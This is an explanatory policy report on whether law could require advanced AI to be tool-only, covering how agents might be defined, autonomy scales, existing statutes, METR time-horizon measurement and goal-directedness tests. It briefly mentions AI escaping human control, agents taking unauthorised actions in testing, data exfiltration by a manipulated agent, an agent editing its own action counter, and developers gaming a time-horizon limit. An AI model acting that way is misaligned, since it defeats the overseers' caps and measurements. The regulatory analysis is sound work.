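# Whether the Law Could Require AI to Be Tool-Only: Definition and Enforcement

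## What a tool-only mandate would require

A tool-only mandate is a legal rule under which advanced AI may answer questions, make predictions or give advice, but may not act on its own. No such rule appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. Some researchers want one because people have less time to step in before a mistake does harm when AI acts without supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, raises this concern about AI agents. Others fear that a very capable system with goals of its own could escape human control. The 2026 bills against self-improving and superintelligent AI contain parts of the idea.

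### Models, scaffolding and agents

A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. It does nothing between calls. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the network and adjust it whenever its predictions are poor, until it learns by imitation to continue a document much as a human author would have. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not, using human judges or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. The reward can also depend on the outcome of a whole chain of actions, which is why some would-be regulators care more about this stage than about pretraining.

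Scaffolding is ordinary software around a model. For example, a program that handles a company's supplier invoices might send the model a goal (settle what falls due this week), the state of the ledger and a list of operations the model may request. The model might then output a line of text requesting the terms of one invoice. The program looks them up, adds them to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs either a payment request, which the program passes to the bank, or a statement that nothing remains to do. Together, the model and scaffolding form an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human involvement between them.

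Without the loop and the bank connection, the same model reads the same ledger, recommends that the company pay three invoices and dispute the fourth, and stops. A clerk then acts on the recommendation. A tool-only mandate is hard to write mostly because the system that advises and the system that pays may contain exactly the same network.

Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven legal and policy frameworks with developers' own documentation in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that a huge, state-of-the-art model that only produces text on request has no agency, while a smaller, older one running in a loop with permission to change a database has a great deal. They also reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels, since software either loops or does not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) instead reads the EU AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as a spectrum, from agents that need a person's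 confirmation for every action to agents that need none. The two views can be combined, because even if the presence of a loop is a yes-or-no question, the number of turns before a person looks can vary, and a law can limit that number.

The software around a model affects how it behaves as well as what it can reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing experiments from 2024 and 2025, reports that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same model does as a chatbot. So a model that passes its safety tests in conversation may still fail them as an agent that makes payments.

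The words "tool" and "agent" are both ambiguous here. Engineers say "tools" to mean whatever a model can use through its scaffolding, such as a web browser or a payment connection, so a system with many tools is an agent, the opposite of a "tool AI". Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of somebody else and can bind them to a contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent resembles a legal agent in function, since it works towards another party's objectives, but need not be a legal person. A statute that used "agent" without defining it would invite argument over which meaning applied, and a judge would find little elsewhere to settle the matter. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in the major treaties, statutes or regulations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the drafters of the EU AI Act omitted the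 term on purpose because they wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture.

### Four different rules

People who call for tool-only AI can mean at least four different rules, which apply to different people at different times. All four need a threshold for "advanced" AI, or they would cover every small model in office software.

**A ban on building agents** applies to developers. The firm that makes the invoice payer breaks the law when it assembles the system, even if the system only ever pays imaginary invoices on a test machine. The adviser stays lawful. It is hard to decide what "building" should cover. It could mean writing the loop and the bank connection, which many ordinary programmers can do, or training a model to be good at such work, which happens long before anybody has thought about these particular invoices.

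**A ban on deploying agents** would still allow research. A developer could build an agent that makes payments, test it and publish the results. The offence would begin only when somebody used the agent on real accounts. The drafter would have to decide whether using it on the developer's own accounts counts as deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for internal use as well as for offering a system to customers, so it would count under that definition. The choice matters because outsiders know very little about the systems AI companies use in-house, and a ban confined to sales would not cover them.

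**An autonomy cap** would let an AI system make payments but limit what it could do unsupervised. The law might require a clerk to approve every payment, or every payment above a certain sum, or it might stop the system after an hour of unattended work. Some vendors already build in such limits. For example, the finance agents that Payouts.com launched in July 2026 execute payouts and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits (Bacudo, 2026, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*). A cap would make these limits mandatory. It is the mildest of the four rules and probably the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a clerk could comply by approving two hundred payments in a morning without reading them.

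**A duty to build only question-answering systems** goes furthest, because it lists what is lawful and forbids everything else. That would include a program that pays an invoice whenever a single call to a model labels it genuine, because the program moves money rather than answering a question. A ban on agents might well miss this program, which has no loop or plan and is hardly an agent. The duty would also forbid a fraud filter that blocks a card payment based on a model's score, which few people have in mind when they worry about AI escaping control. Some versions of the idea extend to the model's design. One is Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which he describes in *Introducing LawZero* as a memoryless system trained to explain and predict rather than to act.

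### Where the idea came from

The distinction between tools and agents entered the debate about AI risk in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, a small organisation devoted to the dangers of AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, leaving the decision to the driver. In his general description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given the data, D. A tool then reports the calculation to the user, with A's likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out A.

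Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate these steps, they can write the version that reports and leave out the one that executes. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, since it isn't trying to bring anything about. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He thought the right response to that was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He proposed no law, but such measures are not far from a ban on deployment.

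Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the criticised institute later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. His main complaint was that the design sounds safe only in ordinary language, and he called an instruction to only make suggestions "just more English". A program that shows people plans must still search for them and choose which of many possible explanations to show. That choice is already an action on a person. If the program selects explanations by their results, it may favour false ones. If it selects them for accuracy, it may favour a forecast that comes true only because the listener acts on it. Users also cannot always check the advice, since the full reason for a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

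Yudkowsky also denied that software normally advises rather than acts. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots move without human approval for each movement, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Karnofsky's distinction between working out an action and executing it matches the current boundary between a model and its scaffolding almost exactly, because a model's output is only text until another program acts on it. A rule could therefore apply at that boundary. But Yudkowsky's examples show that much harmless machinery also executes actions, so a rule against any software that acts without asking would outlaw a car's stability control. His objection about advice applies to all four rules, since the invoice adviser can still recommend a ruinous payment that a busy clerk then makes. Anyone drafting an autonomy cap needs to know precisely what a person's approval of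 a machine's suggestion adds, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in stating this.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused on the industry that develops AI rather than on a single machine. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing set of services, each with a bounded task. His standard example was translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text, however much it knows about the world. Agents would be one class of product among others. General capability would come from services that develop other services, and would not require one all-purpose agent that rewrites itself.

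Drexler also partly answered Yudkowsky by arguing that developers can optimise advice for how well an action would turn out if the client took it, without optimising it to make the client take it. He granted that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. He offered the services model both as a description of how AI was developing and as a pattern for safety guidelines to prescribe. But he conceded that people could combine services into agents of any complexity, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the model into law.

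Drexler's scheme is looser than a tool-only mandate. It has room for an agent that pays invoices, provided the job is bounded, and it excludes only the open-ended kind. Much of what companies have bought since then fits his description fairly well, including the products that a mandate would prohibit. (Critics of tool AI have a separate argument, that tools lose to agents in commercial competition.)

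### Agents in use in late 2026

In October 2026 the payments firms BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced the first live pilot in which AI agents initiate and complete invoice payments through suppliers' websites (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). The buyer still approves each invoice, according to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026). In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up AI agents of some kind, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents reported scaling agents that write software. The 1,719 respondents, from 97 countries, were answering about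 their own employers, so these percentages are shares of respondents, not of firms (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

A ban on building or deploying agents would therefore take working products away from paying customers. Either ban would end the BILL pilot, but the pilot could well survive a cap, since a person approves each invoice before the agent pays it. Many customers might not much miss an agent that pays their bills. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) cites a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses in which 31% wanted their financial institution's AI to track expenses and bills, and 21% wanted it to pay them.

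### What any proposal has to answer

A court must be able to apply the definition. For example, if a clerk approves an invoice on Monday, and on Thursday the software chooses the account and the time of payment, a judge must be able to decide whether the software acted "on its own".

The definition must also cover tools that customers turn into agents. A developer may sell an AI system that only gives advice, and a customer may then write software that runs it in a loop and connects it to a bank account. The mandate must say whether the developer or the customer is liable, because otherwise there is no one to enforce it against in such cases.

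In the United States, the rule must also be constitutional. A court could see a law about what an AI system may output, or what code a programmer may write, as a law about speech.

Finally, somebody has to be able to detect a breach. Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before admitting it to a supplier's portal, PYMNTS reported, but agents from another firm, Melio, work through suppliers' existing billing systems with no new enrolment. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's observation that the infrastructure to identify and register AI agents is still missing. Without it, a supplier may be unable to tell whether an agent or a clerk made a payment.

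## Defining an agent by what it is allowed to do

An interface test defines an agent by the connections and permissions its operator gives it. A judge applying it to the invoice payer would ignore the network inside and ask four things: whether the system has tools, what it can change with them, whether it keeps running after it delivers an answer, and whether it can act before a person approves. A statute could treat any one of these as enough or require several.

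Defining an agent by its permissions is attractive mainly because permissions are recorded in configuration files, access logs and source code, which a court can order a firm to produce. Osmond and Jego criticise regulators for describing agents as systems that reason and decide, because an auditor can check which databases a program may write to but cannot inspect a "judgement call".

### Definitions already in law

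Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that pays invoices meets every element of this definition, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains. So does a system that only advises a clerk on paying them, because recommendations count as outputs. This breadth is harmless in the Act, which then classifies systems by their use, but a tool-only mandate has to distinguish between these two systems.

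US law already has a definition closer to that line. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which gives electronic contracts the same force as paper ones, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, without "review or action by an individual at the time of the action or response". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, uses almost the same words but leaves out "at the time of the action or response".

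That phrase matters when a clerk approves an invoice on Monday and software chooses the account and time of payment on Thursday. Under the federal wording, the software is an electronic agent because nobody reviews anything on Thursday. Under the state wording, a lawyer could argue that Monday's approval was the review. Drafters of a tool-only statute would have to choose between the two wordings.

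Both laws exist to make contracts valid when a machine takes part in forming them. They forbid nothing, so a broad definition does no harm. The official comment to the uniform act calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. A ban that used the same definition would cover the checkout of every online shop.

The older law of agency is less useful because, as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*, it requires both sides to agree to the arrangement, and software cannot agree to anything. They instead adopt a technical definition of an AI agent as an artificial entity that follows an objective and changes the state of its environment. They note that text alone can also do harm, but a person has to interpret it and act on it first, which lessens the effect.

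Two recent proposals in Congress mention agents without settling what counts as one. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, gives no definition of an agent, although a firm can hardly keep the inventory of agents that the bill envisages without one. The vagueness matters less than it would in a ban, because Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary, though federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. If NIST writes a workable definition, a later mandate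 could use it.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act defines a "custodial user agent". DLA Piper (2026) quotes the definition as a software-based agent "expressly authorized by a user to interact with a large online platform provider", in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition itself uses the word "agent", and the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) lists no general term for an AI agent among the key terms. Defining this software by good conduct makes sense because the draft is meant to guarantee it access to platforms. A prohibition that defined agents the same way would cover authorised agents but not unauthorised ones. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the draft does not address an agent that takes over a user's browser and deals with the platform "as" the user.

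"Permission" can mean what the operator has authorised or what the system's connections make technically possible. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) ties the Stop Rogue AI Act to incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions during testing. An interface test that relied on written instructions would have classed those systems by what they were supposed to do. The technical meaning is safer for a drafter and easier to prove.

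### How developers define agents

AI companies don't agree on a definition either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The two definitions can classify the same program differently. A program that pays an invoice whenever a single call to a model labels it genuine arguably fits OpenAI's definition, because it accomplishes a task independently. It does not fit Anthropic's, because the programmer fixed the process in advance.

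Osmond and Jego tried to build a common definition of an agent from the documentation of six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They describe an autonomous system that pursues defined goals "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". It perceives context, plans, and carries out multi-step actions through tools, external systems and other agents. It also adapts to human feedback and operates within "prescribed instructions and guardrails".

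This definition fairly describes the products on sale, but it would make a poor prohibition. Read literally, its last clause excludes an agent with no guardrails, the kind a legislator would most want to catch. A drafter could delete that clause. The word "minimal" is harder to fix, because the definition gives a court no number to apply, and a firm whose clerk approves one payment in fifty would argue that its human intervention was more than minimal.

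Osmond and Jego also warn that a rule defining agentic AI as level 4 or 5 on a scale of autonomy creates a safe harbour for level 3, which they describe as a single model that plans and executes multi-step actions without persisting afterwards. Such a system already has the loop and the tools. The warning holds for any threshold set above the point where the loop begins, but they do not name the scale, and level 3 means different things on different scales.

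### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE as evidence that regulation can be based on such a scale. Driving is easier to grade than office work, though, because it involves one task and one driver, and the levels mostly settle who has to watch the road. An office agent may do forty kinds of work for six people, so a scale for it would have more to cover.

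*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks them by the role left to the user. The table matches the two scales by rank, so levels in the same row are not necessarily equivalent.

| Rank | What the model controls (Mitchell) | What the user does (Feng) |
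|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Nothing beyond its own output | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| Second | Which preset branch the program follows | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent |
| Third | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Consultant: supplies preferences and feedback |
| Fourth | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
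| Highest | New code, which it writes and runs | Observer: watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

An invoice agent that runs in a loop and needs a clerk's signature for each payment is in the fourth row of both columns. If the firm removes the signature requirement, the agent stays in the fourth row on the left but moves to the last row on the right, where the user only observes. A statute that referred to "level 4" would therefore have to include its own scale.

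Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and what its tools can affect. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy and little power to affect anything. An agent with many tools that stops to consult its user has less autonomy but more power. A law that measured autonomy alone would classify the calculator agent as the more dangerous of the two.

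They propose that a government agency, a nonprofit or a company issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher, and the certifier would run its own tests. In the test they sketch, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a set pass mark, it is at the highest level. If it fails, a person starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. They think that reading the code can only be a preliminary check, since it doesn't show how agent and user interact. Osmond and Jego disagree, and would judge an agent entirely by its code and permissions. A court would probably want both the code, to show what the system could do unasked, and the test, to show what users had to do in practice.

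Their scheme counts another AI as a possible "user", which suits engineers who build teams of agents. In a statute this would be dangerous, because a firm could meet an approval rule by having one model approve another's payments. The law would have to specify a human user to prevent this.

### Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research offers the most developed version of an autonomy cap in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). His concern is human extinction and irreversible catastrophe. He argues that thresholds based on the computing power used in training miss agents whose ability comes from reasoning at the time of use, and he would instead regulate what agents do.

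The danger of an action depends on circumstances. A bill payment that is harmless when the account is full may be ruinous when it is nearly empty. Engineers usually handle this by marking some states as unsafe, but nobody can observe the full state of an open environment or list every state that leads to catastrophe. Osogami therefore ignores the state and considers only the sequence of actions, which the agent can record. A sequence is acceptable if it carries low risk from any normal starting point.

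He then extends the permitted length one step at a time. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions in a row without a human. Only designated actions need to count, such as calls to outside software or dealings with people, not each word the model generates. When several agents work together, the rule applies to the whole graph of their joint actions. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum number of unsupervised steps and evidence that shorter runs are safe, and a regulator would decide.

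A court could count the number of steps, which makes it a clearer test than the word "minimal." The evidence is weak, though, because an agent with twenty permitted actions has about ten trillion possible ten-step sequences. Nobody can test them all, so a regulator would have to extrapolate from a sample, and Osogami gives no statistical standard for how large that sample should be.

Developers could also manipulate the count, since they define what counts as one action. A firm could replace two hundred payment requests with a single request called "settle all approved invoices" and report one action. Osogami's partial answer is that an agent is not fit for deployment if its permitted actions are too open-ended to check individually, and a regulator could refuse the bundled request on that ground. He suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down at the limit. A counter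 in the scaffolding would be more reliable, provided the agent has no permission to edit it. He admits that he has no solution for several agents that cooperate by chance.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, then at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, the top level of their scale. They define these as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted the claims under fourteen values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and judged how giving up human control affected each value. They found that both benefits and risks grew for some values, such as efficiency, and that risk rose with autonomy for privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy.

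This argument is based on reading and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Its strongest point is about security. At the first four levels, a developer has chosen all the code that can run and can block, for instance, any communication with outsiders. At the fifth, the system can run code that no developer foresaw. This difference in kind gives a drafter a natural place to draw the line.

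They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People caught the error by checking other warning systems, which supports a tool-only mandate. But the example also counts against one, because the computers only gave advice, and that advice alone sent bomber crews running to their stations.

Some researchers who disagree with Mitchell and colleagues think that strong AI could offset human error, or that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even then.

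The legal problem is deciding what counts as a predefined constraint. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes ordinary coding agents that write code, run tests, fix faults and deploy the result to a staging server. If the limits of the test machine count as predefined constraints, these agents are lawful, and so is almost any other agent confined in some way. If they don't count, a ban would prohibit one of the most widely used kinds of agent.

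### Five hard cases

Suppose first that a clerk asks a chatbot how to clear a backlog and pastes each command it writes into the payment system without reading it. The chatbot has no tools, so it counts as a tool under the interface test, which is too narrow here. The clerk acts without interpreting, so the step that Riedl and Desai describe as blunting harm is missing. Under the E-SIGN wording, pasting is still "action by an individual". A drafter could require review as well as action and put the duty on the clerk's employer, but it is difficult to prove that someone didn't read something. It may be reasonable to leave this gap open, because a person pastes slowly, can stop, and can be held legally responsible.

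A more serious failure is that a rule requiring only human approval would let through an agent with an "approve all" button. Feng and colleagues observe that if one simple approval is all that separates a level 4 agent from completing a task, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent. The drafter can ban the button by requiring each approval to relate to a specific payment, with its amount and recipient on the screen, but a bored clerk could still approve two hundred payments without checking them. The model also shouldn't choose which actions are important enough to need approval, since Feng and colleagues doubt that agents can do this reliably. It is better to write a fixed sum into the scaffolding, above which any payment needs approval.

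Whether a model that only searches the web counts as an agent depends on the wording of the definition. Feng and colleagues count fetching information from a website as an action. Riedl and Desai require a change in the environment, which reading a page ordinarily doesn't cause. If having any tool is enough, the rule is too broad and covers many chatbots that look things up before answering. An exemption for read-only access would fix most of this, but searches also send text out, and an agent under an attacker's influence could put confidential data into a query or a web address. A narrower exemption might cover searches of a stored copy of the web or of a list of approved sites.

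Every morning at seven, the fourth system emails the clerk a list of the invoices due that day. Nobody prompts it or approves the email, so a test based on persistence or on acting without approval would wrongly cover it. To fix this, the definition should require that the system can change something, and should exempt delivering an answer to the person who asked for it. The exemption has to be that narrow so that it doesn't cover the same program emailing ten thousand customers. If the system remembers each morning's answer and uses it in the next morning's question, the schedule becomes a loop that takes one step a day, and a cap on hours of running time would miss it.

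The last case is a controller that reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. It has an objective, changes its environment and runs indefinitely without anyone approving its actions, so it meets Riedl and Desai's definition almost word for word. The rule plainly covers too much here, as it would with Yudkowsky's self-adjusting cars. Mitchell and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a system as an agent only if it creates plans suited to its context. *Law at the Speed of AI* avoids it by covering only systems that use AI to select their actions, though it deliberately includes robots, drones and vehicles. That excludes the simple boiler controller but still covers a heating system run by a small neural network, which only a threshold for "advanced" AI would exclude.

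### Setting permissions as other fields do

Defenders of the interface test can reply that none of this is unusual. Banks commonly require two people to release a large transfer. US federal rules stop truck drivers after eleven hours at the wheel, and people accept the rule as workable even though a tired driver is also dangerous at ten hours. Courts have long judged whether people exceeded their permissions. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who is told to spend up to $100 on a courier, spends $150, and may have to pay the other $50. If the agent is software, the law must name a person to pay the excess.

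The reply works well against the approval button, the web search and the daily email, where the trouble is loose wording that a careful drafter can mostly fix. It works less well against the unread command, where the system's permissions are not the problem.

Defining an agent by what it is allowed to do also changes the kind of law needed. Osogami expects each type of agent to have its own list of permitted actions and its own limit, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers compile an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A legislature cannot write such lists for every trade. It would have to delegate them to a regulator, as it does with drugs or aircraft, and the single definition in the statute would determine which agents need a licence.

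An agent's permissions can also change after a regulator has reviewed it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, adding a new tool can invalidate an agent's certificate, and the developer then has to reapply. A tool-only mandate would need the same rule, because an AI that only gives advice can make payments as soon as someone connects it to a bank account, and that person may be a customer the developer has never met.

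## Defining an agent by what it can do

Under a capability test, the law would forbid any system that scores above a set threshold on a measure of autonomy or goal pursuit, regardless of its connections and permissions. This would include a system that can only exchange text with a user. If a customer can connect an advice-only system to a bank account in an afternoon, legislators have good reason to regulate what the system could do once connected.

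This approach settles several cases that an interface test handles poorly. A boiler controller scores zero on a test of office or software work, so the law doesn't cover it. The "approve all" button makes no difference, because the test doesn't count approvals. The ban also covers a chatbot whose commands a clerk pastes in without reading them, if the chatbot scores high enough.

Defining an agent by what it can do works worst for the two invoice programs, the adviser and the payer. They may use the same neural network, and if they do, a tester who runs that network in a loop with tools will give both programs the same score. A capability test therefore limits how good a tool may be, which many supporters of tool-only AI do not want.

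### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

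METR first measures how long people take to finish each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates.

It then puts the model in scaffolding, tries it on a small set of practice tasks and adjusts the set-up. After that, the agent attempts each main task six times, for about a thousand runs in all. A program marks each run pass or fail, and human reviewers check the runs that look like cheating.

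Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. For each model, the fit gives h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

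An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A statute that said only "eight hours" could therefore be read as an autonomy cap on running time or a capability limit on task difficulty, and the two would cover different systems. A model's reliability can also vary among tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

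### Values and error ranges in 2026

In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a May estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR then warned that its test suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

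The intervals are wide because long tasks are scarce. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only five of those. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. A regulator could charge developers for this cost.

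METR released a longer task suite on November 20, 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of frontier models doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so its figures for long tasks still rest partly on guesswork.

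*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves, on which a legal limit depends, were less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the normal spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of eight hours could mean anything from three and a half to eighteen hours.

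Choices made after testing also affect the result. When METR left out the tasks it had published and kept only the private ones, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks where the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The horizon fell because the fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. A developer close to a legal limit on time horizon could therefore lower its model's score by making the model more reliable on short tasks.

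A legal limit on the length of tasks an AI can complete would separate models that barely differ if it were set between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder.

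### An eight-hour limit at 50% and at 80%

Suppose a statute forbids any model with a time horizon above eight hours, and a tester measures a model at h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to the values for Opus 4.6. By the formula, the model completes about 82% of one-hour tasks, 56% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of forty-hour tasks.

If the statute specifies 50% success, the horizon is h, or 12 hours, and the model is illegal. For 80% success, METR multiplies h by (1/4)^(1/β), which is roughly a tenth when β is 0.6. The horizon is then about 1 hour 11 minutes, and the same model is lawful by a wide margin. The results differ because the model passes 56% of eight-hour tasks, which is more than 50% but less than 80%.

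At the same slope, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 81 hours, or two working weeks, to have an 80% horizon of eight hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from 12 hours to 81 would take about ten months. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% would therefore postpone the ban by most of a year.

The right percentage depends on the harm. A business that wants its invoices paid cares about reliability, so 80% or higher suits it. Someone who fears that an AI system will escape control should choose a much lower figure, because a system that can retry may need to succeed only once. But horizons at low success rates are hard to measure. The 10% horizon of the same model is about 467 hours, while the suite behind the Opus 4.6 figure had no task longer than 30 hours. Horizons at very high success rates are also hard to measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly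 because doing so would require many more tasks.

### Measuring goals instead of skill

A time horizon measures skill at assigned tasks, not whether a system pursues goals of its own, which is what worries many supporters of a mandate. Researchers are trying to detect goal pursuit directly in two ways.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the invoice program pays early to avoid late fees. An examiner could remove the fees, or make the payment command cancel invoices, and see whether the program adapts or keeps sending the same command, as a fixed script would.

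Their method formalises this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. One layer holds ordinary variables, such as the payment and the fee. A second layer holds the mechanisms that determine them, such as how payments lead to fees and how the program chooses. An algorithm changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. If the program's rule of choice responds to a change in how an outcome comes about, even when that outcome has no further effects, the algorithm labels the choice as a decision and the outcome as something the program values. It produces a labelled diagram rather than a score.

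In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues instead give a system a numerical score. The examiner proposes a goal and models an agent that pursues it imperfectly, with a reliability that can be set anywhere from random to perfect choice. The examiner then finds the setting that best predicts what the real system does. The score is how much better the model predicts the behaviour at that setting than random guessing does.

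For example, if the program chooses between two bank accounts and takes the cheaper one nine times in ten, it scores about 0.53 bits per choice, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. It would score 1 if it always took the cheaper account and 0 if it chose at random.

The two methods can give different results for a boiler controller. A controller that always heats a cold room gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of keeping the room warm. By Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent, because it would go on sending the "on" signal after somebody had rewired the boiler to cool the room. But the system would count as an agent if the examiner included the engineer who would then redesign the controller.

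A court would run into the same difficulty with language models. Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to choose the variables and decide how long the system may take to adapt, including whether its developer may retrain it. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires someone to propose the goal. Any consistent behaviour perfectly fits at least one goal, that of behaving in exactly that way, so experts for the prosecution and the developer could reach opposite results from the same logs.

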